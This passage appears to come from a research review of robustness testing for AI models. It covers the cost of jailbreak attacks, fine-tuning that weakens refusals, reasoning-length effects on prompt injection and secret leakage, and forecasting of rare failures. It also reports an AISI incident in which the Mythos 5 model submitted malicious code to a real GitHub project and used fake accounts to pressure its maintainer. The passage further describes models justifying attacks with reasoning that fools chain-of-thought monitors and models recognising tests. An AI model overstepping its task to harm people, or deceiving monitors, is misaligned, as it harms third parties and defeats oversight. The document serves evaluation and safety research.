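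The mathematics results may also exaggerate the models' weakness. Damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K, and a reader can correct "expkains" more easily than a mistyped price. Romanou and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving mathematical expressions unchanged.

Tests of the models now in use are narrower. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of what models invent, tested six wordings of one creative prompt. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude scored higher on four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra on the other two. But a creative prompt has no correct answer, and a model may reasonably interpret two wordings as slightly different requests.

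*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability when it asked models what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. The test was fairly gentle, because two other models had already removed any paraphrase they judged to have changed the meaning. Individual choices can also change while the overall rate stays steady.

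### Prompts meant to defeat safeguards

Someone trying to get past a model's refusals can keep rewording a request until one version works. Testers usually report the attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts. This rate doesn't distinguish a model that complies on the first attempt from one that complies on the tenth, and it doesn't reflect that some kinds of attempt require far more computation than others.

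Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the cost in arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about

2 × N × L operations

so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. The researchers add up the cost of running the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and a judge model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. They then plot the success rate against the average computation used, and record how much it takes to reach a 50% success rate.

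A template-based attack puts the request into ready-made wording, and a rewriting attack uses a second language model to revise it. A gradient-based attack uses the target model's gradients to search for text that makes refusal less likely. Of the three, the gradient-based attack takes the most computation, because each step tests many candidate changes. It also requires access to the target model's weights.

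To find out how robustness changes during training, Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The versions came from base training, supervised tuning on example answers, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates after up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests, averaged over ten runs, and the computation the gradient-based attack needed to reach 50% success.

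| Last training stage | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Template-based | Operations to reach 50%, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59 trillion |
| Supervised tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% | Not reached |
| Preference tuning | 52% | 75% | 67% | 521 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% | 504 trillion |

The base model's 100% attack success rate is unsurprising because nobody had yet trained it to refuse. More importantly, the model was hardest to attack after supervised tuning and became easier to attack in the two later stages. The last stage made no clear difference under the gradient-based attack, since the margins of error around 52% and 54% overlap, but the success rate rose by 23 percentage points under the template-based attack.

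Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers over careful refusals. They did not test these explanations by changing the training. All four versions come from one model family, so another developer's preference tuning could have a different effect. The success rate ignores refusals of harmless requests, so it alone does not show which version is best to deploy.

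In Qwen2.5, greater model size gave some protection against the gradient-based attack and very little against the template-based attack, which takes less computation. After ten steps, the gradient-based attack had a success rate of 99% on the smallest model and 73% on the largest, while the template-based rate fell only from 99% to 94%. The computation needed to reach 50% success is harder to interpret. It was 20 times as high for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 0.5-billion-parameter model under the gradient-based attack, and 2.8 times as high under the template-based attack. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large. The template-based figure grew less partly because it includes the computation used by the judge, whose size stayed the same.

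An attacker can also save computation by searching for attacks on a smaller model and then using them on the larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, treating its weights as secret. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and the success rate soon levelled off as the search used more computation.

Safety training can protect against one kind of attack and not another. The rewriting attack succeeded 75% of the time against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training through reinforcement learning, compared with 98% against the ordinary version. The gradient-based attack succeeded more often against the safety-trained version, at 67% compared with 36%. The extra training had used attacks written in natural language, and gradient-based attacks often produce text that looks nothing like it. Protection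 also varied by subject. Harassment needed the most computation for the template-based attack to reach a 50% success rate, about five times as much as cybercrime.

None of these attacks was designed to beat a particular defence, so stronger adaptive attacks could well succeed more often. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which such attacks defeated 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had reported almost no failures.

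### Fine-tuning after release

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can unintentionally make it more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the data contain nothing harmful. Researchers reported this effect in text models in 2023, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that process sound.

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can make it less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on harmful examples reduced it further.

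Hidden triggers often survive retraining on clean data, which almost never contains them. But harmful requests have much in common with ordinary ones, so a model retrained only on examples of complying with instructions may learn to comply with harmful ones too.

Fine-tuning seems to disable refusal without erasing the model's ability to recognise harm. The audio models still showed internal signs that a request was harmful after their refusals weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar account of text models, in which fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and why developers can recover them.

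Preventing the loss may reduce performance on the new task. *RefusalGuard* proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves the internal structure behind refusals, and models fine-tuned this way on GSM8K stayed much safer than ordinarily tuned ones. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B with harmful training data, the protected model scored 63.5% on GSM8K, compared with 72.5% for the ordinarily tuned one. As with compression, a team should repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning and also check how well the model does the new task.

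### The dispute over longer reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. The team used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against the attacks.

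Longer reasoning helped models resist attacks most clearly on tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In one experiment, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage where an attacker pushed for a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also tends to improve performance on ordinary inputs.

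OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at all three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

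Longer reasoning did not clearly help models refuse requests for harmful information when an automated attacker could rephrase the requests freely. At every level of reasoning, the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity in the model's policy, which extra reasoning cannot resolve. If an attacker removes the obvious sign of bad intent, the policy may allow the new request, even though the answer would still be useful for the original purpose.

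In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed part of this result on 12 open models. They fixed the number of tokens each model used for reasoning, stopping it or making it continue as needed. When they raised this number from 100 to 16,000, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. As in OpenAI's tests, refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

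The result reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. A model may write a secret in its working and then leave it out of the reply, which protects the secret only if nobody else can read the working. Longer reasoning gives more opportunities for such a leak. If every token carries at least a probability p of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is at least

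1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token carries a risk p of 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens vary in risk, but the measurements moved in the predicted direction. As the token limit rose, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection, judged by its reasoning alone, fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its robustness against revealing secrets fell by roughly 60%.

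The steep fall for prompt injection is the less worrying of the two. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who injects an instruction usually wants to control the final output, so mentioning the instruction in the reasoning may do no harm. A secret or a set of dangerous instructions does harm as soon as the attacker can read it. The two studies are compatible because OpenAI measured attacks on the final answer, while the reversal concerns the reasoning before it.

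Hiding the reasoning removes much of the risk, but not all. Participants in a competition extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also take a harmful action before it reaches its final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write requests to outside software as they reasoned. Phi-4's resistance to making unsafe requests fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The software was not real, so the result only suggests how a working agent might behave.

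In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust. To follow a security instruction, a model must interpret the input correctly, and a strong attack may prevent that. The paper's evidence comes from models that answer questions about images, not from text-only models.

One study compared three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, the researchers used projected gradient descent to make each model give a wrong answer about an image, and counted the steps the attack needed. They increased the model's computation by repeating a reminder to trust the text of the prompt over the image. In another experiment, the models classified 200 photographs, either immediately or after reasoning. Other researchers had altered these photographs to fool different models.

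| Adversarial training | Attack steps, no reminder | Attack steps, five reminders | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The attack results strongly support the argument. Five reminders made the attack on the most robust model take about two and a half times as many steps, but barely slowed the attack on the model without adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 64/255, large enough to change what a picture shows. To make the most robust model call a football a cube, the attack had to make the ball visibly boxy. With a smaller budget, the reminders also helped the lightly trained model.

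The photograph results are weaker. McDonald and colleagues report that only the adversarially trained models improved significantly, but they set a strict threshold for significance. The model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points and the lightly trained one 9.5, a difference of six photographs. A test on a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, is more persuasive. That model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images.

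Their argument could also explain why reasoning helps so little with typing errors. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only reduced the average loss caused by three kinds of word-level change from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The changes also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points when it reasoned at length and by 9.3 when it did not reason, although its accuracy on clean text was almost the same in both settings. If a model misreads a word or number at the start, more reasoning may only build on the mistake.

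## Predicting and diagnosing failures in deployment

A model can pass every test before release and still fail in use, for two reasons. Users may send inputs unlike the ones in the test, a difference called distribution shift. They also send far more inputs than any tester can, so a failure too rare to appear in a test can still occur many times after release. Collecting more realistic test data reduces distribution shift but does little about the difference in volume, because a typical test has hundreds or thousands of prompts and a popular language model receives billions a day.

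### Failures too rare for the test

If each query independently has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million failure, this is about 0.1% in 1,000 queries and 63% in a million. In a billion queries, the developer should expect about 1,000 failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million or higher with 95% confidence would take about three million test queries with no failures.

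The calculation assumes that p stays the same after release, but distribution shift can change it, for example when somebody posts a rare jailbreak online.

Even without any shift, a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how likely a prompt is to cause a failure. A model might refuse one prompt 999 times in 1,000 and refuse another every time in a billion attempts. A tester who samples one response to each will probably record two refusals, although the first prompt is much more likely to cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour in question.

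Many prompts that each have a small chance of eliciting a harmful output can together pose a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.00005 probability of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. In experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

To forecast the most dangerous prompt among n deployed prompts, Jones and colleagues first convert each test prompt's elicitation probability p into a score:

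ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and pair each with the share of test prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. Finally, they fit a straight line

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

and extend it to a share of 1 in n. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in random samples. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a shape called the Gumbel distribution, on which this relationship is nearly linear.

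A straight line here means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it again gives 5.18 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, which is a probability of 0.6%. For 100,000 prompts the forecast is 2.1%, and for a million it is 5.4%. (The real method fits ten points instead of two.)

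Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. For most tests, the team calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

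The comparison method, a log-normal forecast, fits a bell curve to all the scores and calculates from it how high the highest score should be. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

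The log-normal method does worse because its curve is largely determined by ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the extremes. It underestimated the highest risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

The method looks less dependable in the table than the 86% figure suggests. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Over the full range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been off by a factor of thousands. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of test prompts can tilt it considerably.

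The straight line also forecast better than the log-normal method, though by a smaller margin, in a test of misaligned choices, such as a model choosing to avoid being shut down. The instructions telling the model what job it has varied across the test. When no instructions in the test sample had made the model prefer the misaligned option, the straight line's forecast of the highest probability of that option was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method.

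None of the forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a longer one would mean running millions or billions of prompts. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts may need to forecast failures in a real deployment six orders of magnitude larger.

### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

An attacker can also send the same prompt many times. If the prompt has elicitation probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But Jones and colleagues cite work by Hughes and others in which the share of requests that had succeeded grew predictably, and much more gradually, with the number of attempts.

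Averaging over prompts that differ in difficulty can produce this slower pattern. Suppose the elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of prompts that still haven't worked after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

The share of prompts still unsuccessful after k attempts very nearly follows a power law, in which multiplying k by ten divides the share by about ten. The share is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99, and 0.1% after 999. If every prompt instead had a success probability of exactly 0.5 per attempt, the same average, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts and practically none after 99.

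The easy prompts succeed early, so the ones that remain are harder than average and the unsuccessful share falls more slowly. How much the decline slows depends on how many prompts have a per-attempt success probability p near zero. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(c−1), for some positive c, the unsuccessful share after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−c). With c = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts reduce it only tenfold.

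A power law measured over a few hundred attempts may not hold over more attempts. If some prompts can never work, the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded levels off above zero. If every prompt has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each attempt, that share declines exponentially after several thousand attempts. The average also doesn't show how a particular prompt will behave, which is why Jones and colleagues estimate risk for each prompt separately.

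### Rare kinds of input

Extrapolation can go badly wrong when deployment includes a kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a language in which the model is bad at refusing harmful requests. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the extrapolated line describes only the other languages, even though the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

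In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large errors of this sort on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

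Their analysis also helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Chance variation among the ten highest test scores makes the fitted line overestimate on average. The shape of the tail can raise or lower the forecast, and a kind of input missing from the test set lowers it. On the toxic prompts, the underestimates were larger than the overestimates.

A better forecasting formula can't solve this problem if scores on common inputs carry no information about scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, so that its riskiest inputs continue the line:

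1. Split a large collection of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the highest test scores and measure how far it misses the highest deployment scores.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the miss, but only through changes that lower an input's risk.

Without the restriction in the last step, training could make a model predictable by making it uniformly dangerous.

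In the main language test, the model had to keep a password secret. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which is nearly an eightfold reduction in the typical error. Training the same model simply to reduce risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a game where an agent must avoid rare traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to score well. Correcting both forecasts afterwards raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for training to score well.

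The improvement on real prompts was much smaller. A gentler version of the training, applied to a 600-million-parameter model, reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a median factor of 3.3, so the typical error fell by a little under half. The method also needs training data that contains the rare kinds of input, so a developer who has never collected prompts in the neglected language can't use it to make failures in that language predictable.

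### Watching for trouble without labels

Since forecasts cover only the kinds of input the developer expected, an operator also has to notice when the inputs change. Without the correct answers, the operator can monitor only the inputs and the model's outputs. One simple method is to count how often the model's confidence is low.

Suppose a classifier's highest class probability is below 0.6 on 20% of its validation images. On an ordinary day with 400 images, the operator expects 80 of these low-confidence predictions, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. The monitor raises an alarm above 104, three standard deviations over the expected number. If fog increases the share of low-confidence predictions to 30%, the monitor has about a 95% chance of raising the alarm on the first day.

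Chance alone would set off this alarm roughly once in two years, but a team that tracks 50 independent signals of this kind would get about two false alarms a month. Similar images, such as consecutive frames from one camera, also tend to arrive together, so the daily count varies more than the formula assumes. With a million images a day, the standard deviation is only 400 images, so the alarm would go off for a rise from 20% to 20.2%, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

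An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but the error rate may not have risen. The model may still classify unfamiliar images correctly, only with lower confidence. It may also make errors with high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues' conventional network did on attacked digits, and a monitor that counts low-confidence answers would miss them.

Operators can test the stability of each answer by running the model again on a slightly altered input. Khan and T did this by reordering multiple-choice options. On the larger of their two models, the test ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 80.9% of the time.

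Even at that level, the monitor would produce many false alarms. If the warning scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of right answers catches only about 34% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers would produce 45 false alarms and about 34 correct alarms. The monitor would be accurate enough to select answers for a person to check, but not to reject answers automatically.

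Jones and colleagues also suggest a monitor for rare failures, though they didn't test it. The operator would track the highest elicitation probability among recent prompts and update the forecast as traffic arrives. The monitor would use prompts people actually send, so it would be less exposed to distribution shift than a forecast made before release.

### Replaying an incident with a fact changed

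After a failure, investigators can look for its cause by restarting the model from a chosen point with one fact changed. If everything else is the same and the failure recurs less often, the changed fact contributed to it. Activation patching applies the same reasoning to a network's internal states.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used replays to investigate an incident in its own laboratory. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran such tests with internet access and some safety filters off to measure what the models could do. When the intended methods failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*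 (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model's reasoning described the people it attacked as simulated "personas". An obvious explanation is that this mistake caused the attack, and that the model would not have attacked if it had seen evidence that the people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical report.

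On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They inserted statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm anyone.

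With about four insertions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 insertions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Evidence that changed the model's answers did not change its actions, which counts against the simple explanation. An explicit prohibition did change its actions, although with only 25 runs the true attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition's effect is also easier to isolate, because that replay added one item to an otherwise fixed summary. Most of the other replays added several facts at once, so they measure the effect of accumulating evidence rather than of any particular fact.

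Anthropic's own replays suggest that a model is easier to deter before an attack begins than to stop once it is under way. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that warning Mythos 5 about harm to real people before the attack lowered the share of replays in which it started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence of real people raised the share in which the model stopped from 2% to only 5%. Anthropic calls this "momentum," since the model wrote its progress notes as if the plan were settled. AISI's replays began when the malicious code was ready to submit, which may be why the evidence had so little effect there.

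It is also useful to replay a failure with a different model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from the same point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, however, six of seven models (all but Claude Opus 5.5) often attacked even though they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

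The replays also exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with poor evidence. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which human programmers also use. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and every one it observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A monitor that accepts such reasoning will treat the attack as part of the exercise. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company.

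Searching the reasoning for admissions of harm would also miss many attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### When a model recognises a test

A replay or simulated test predicts a model's behaviour in deployment only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it so often recognised that they were simulated, but included it in a larger test of 100 invented hacking exercises. This test measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table also shows how often each model's reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

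| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model may attack more readily than it would in use if it treats its targets as fake, but it may behave better than usual if it suspects that researchers are checking its conduct. That suspicion appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't determine whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

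A simple calculation shows how large the bias could be. If a model recognises a share q of its tests, its measured failure rate is

q × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20% of the rest. The measured rate is 2%, a tenth of the 20% to expect in use. If it instead misbehaves in 20% of the tests it recognises, because it treats them as having no real consequences, and in 2% of the others, the measured rate is 18.2%, about nine times the 2% to expect in use. Researchers usually estimate the share of tests a model recognises from its written reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

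Models appear to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models performed similarly on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but this is weaker evidence that they will behave similarly in deployment if the newer model recognised more of the tests. thezvi takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, which would be right if recognising a test makes models behave better.

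OpenAI's evidence suggests that models sometimes behave worse in tests than in deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison in which models that often engage in metagaming, meaning that they reason about how they are being tested or graded, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be partly because of what a model assumes the test measures. If it assumes that a hacking exercise measures skill, it may treat a warning as one more obstacle to get around.

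Models that did better in those tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they misstated how often each would fail. Developers can reduce this error by building tests from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on a simulation of the company's internal coding traffic.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that the environment is fake. Some models also write this in real use, and Mythos 5 did so while attacking a real person.

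## Software and audits for perturbation testing

Published software can run most of the tests described so far, so a team rarely has to write its own attacks. But the tool and its version affect the result, so an outsider checking a company's robustness claim needs to know exactly what the company ran.

### What goes in and what comes out

| Kind of tool | What the tester supplies | What the tool returns |
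|---|---|---|
| Attack library | A model, labelled inputs and a perturbation budget | Altered inputs, and which of them fooled the model |
| Collection of tested models | The name of a model | The trained network, ready to run |
| Behavioural test suite | A model and rules for how it should behave | The failure rate for each rule |
| Evaluation wrapper for language models | A model, a question set and a list of alterations | Accuracy under each alteration |
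| Interactive tool | Changes made by hand to one input | The model's response, almost at once |

Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are attack libraries. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) counts 55 attacks in Foolbox, and 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART.

RobustBench's leaderboard comes with a collection of tested models. In a worked example, Croce and colleagues load an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and pass it to Foolbox with 50 test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Foolbox's PGD attack leaves a robust accuracy of 58%, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks lower it to 52%. The leaderboard lists a higher figure, 59.53%, for the same network under all four AutoAttack attacks. The difference must come from the small sample, since the margin of error with 50 images is about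 14 points either way.

A collection also makes it easy to test networks on perturbations that their developers did not train for. Under the heaviest fog, the same network classified 31.1% of images correctly, while an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy classified 74.4% correctly. Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across all types of corruption, so fog is an exception.

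CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2020, was an influential early test suite for text. Testers write sentence templates, and the software fills them in to produce many examples. Some tests have a known right answer. Others make a change that should not affect the answer, such as naming a different city in a restaurant review. A third kind makes a change that should shift the answer in a known direction, such as adding a complaint about the waiter. Using all three kinds exposes a model that is stable only because it ignores its input.

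PromptBench is an evaluation wrapper for language models, and Brittlebench applies the same idea to harmless rewordings. A wrapper has to extract the answer from the model's text, so it may mark a correct answer wrong if the format changes.

### From one scene to a larger test

Interactive tools are most useful for finding something worth testing. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web page that shows a 3D scene of a dog or a vehicle to an image classifier. The user moves sliders to rotate the object, blur the background, remove the surface texture or make about 20 other changes. The page updates the classifier's top five predictions and shows which parts of the image activate selected neurons. It can also run two versions of the classifier side by side, such as one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

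Sietzen and colleagues first used Perturber to look for a known weakness, classifiers' reliance on texture over shape. When they gradually changed a dog's shape into a cat's but kept its fur, the ordinary classifier never switched to a cat breed. It did switch when they kept the shape and gave the dog a cat's fur. When they removed all texture, it identified the dog as a piggy bank, while the adversarially trained version identified it as a Siberian husky.

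They then asked five machine-learning researchers to explore the tool, in most cases for about an hour. Two noticed that the adversarially trained classifier was very sensitive to the background, and three noticed that it was sensitive to changes such as zooming and rotation. This was surprising because developers use adversarial training to make a model more stable. But the evidence was weak because it came from a few artificial scenes and a single network design, and three of the five researchers were co-authors of the paper.

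Sietzen and colleagues therefore tested both hypotheses on a different network, ResNet-50. To test the hypothesis about backgrounds, they used an existing set of photographs with misleading backgrounds, on which random guessing would score 11.1%. The ordinary network scored 22.3% and the adversarially trained one scored 12.3%. Adversarially trained networks are often less accurate on clean images too, which may account for part of the gap.

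For rotation, they rendered four 3D objects from seven horizontal angles, at two heights and two distances, which gave 112 images. They chose one angle as the reference and calculated

fluctuation = the sum over angles of ‖l(angle) − l(reference)‖₂ ÷ s

Here l lists the logits of the ten highest-scoring categories in the reference view, and s is the standard deviation of all the logits in that view. Dividing by s keeps a network from looking less stable just because its logits are larger. The adversarially trained network fluctuated considerably more on three of the four objects. All four objects were already in Perturber, so the test extends the finding to another network but not to new objects.

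### Which tools still have maintainers

Perturber's users need only a browser, but most robustness tools depend on other software that keeps changing. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues examined how long developers maintain these tools. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, then searched GitHub with 43 terms and found 334 more candidates. They kept 17 that offered reusable, documented, open-source software for testing robustness, which brought the total to 28. The list is incomplete because they searched only Python projects and looked at no more than ten results per search. It omits RobustBench and CheckList, for example.

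The team called a tool active if anyone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools qualified: ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, including Foolbox, TextAttack, AutoAttack and CleverHans, which has more GitHub stars than any other tool in the study. PromptBench's owners had archived it, making it read-only.

An inactive tool is not necessarily abandoned. AutoAttack, for example, is a fixed standard, and frequent changes would make its results harder to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues also give two figures for the typical time before a tool becomes inactive, 3.39 years and 2.89 years. They differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figure probably measures the time to the last change and the higher one the time to the end of the waiting period.

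When a testing tool is no longer maintained, its code may stop running with current versions of PyTorch or TensorFlow, on which most of these tools depend. This is the main risk for a tester who wants the original code to repeat an old result, and a saved copy of the whole software environment can solve it. A tester supporting a new claim needs current attacks, and an unmaintained library may miss errors that newer methods would find.

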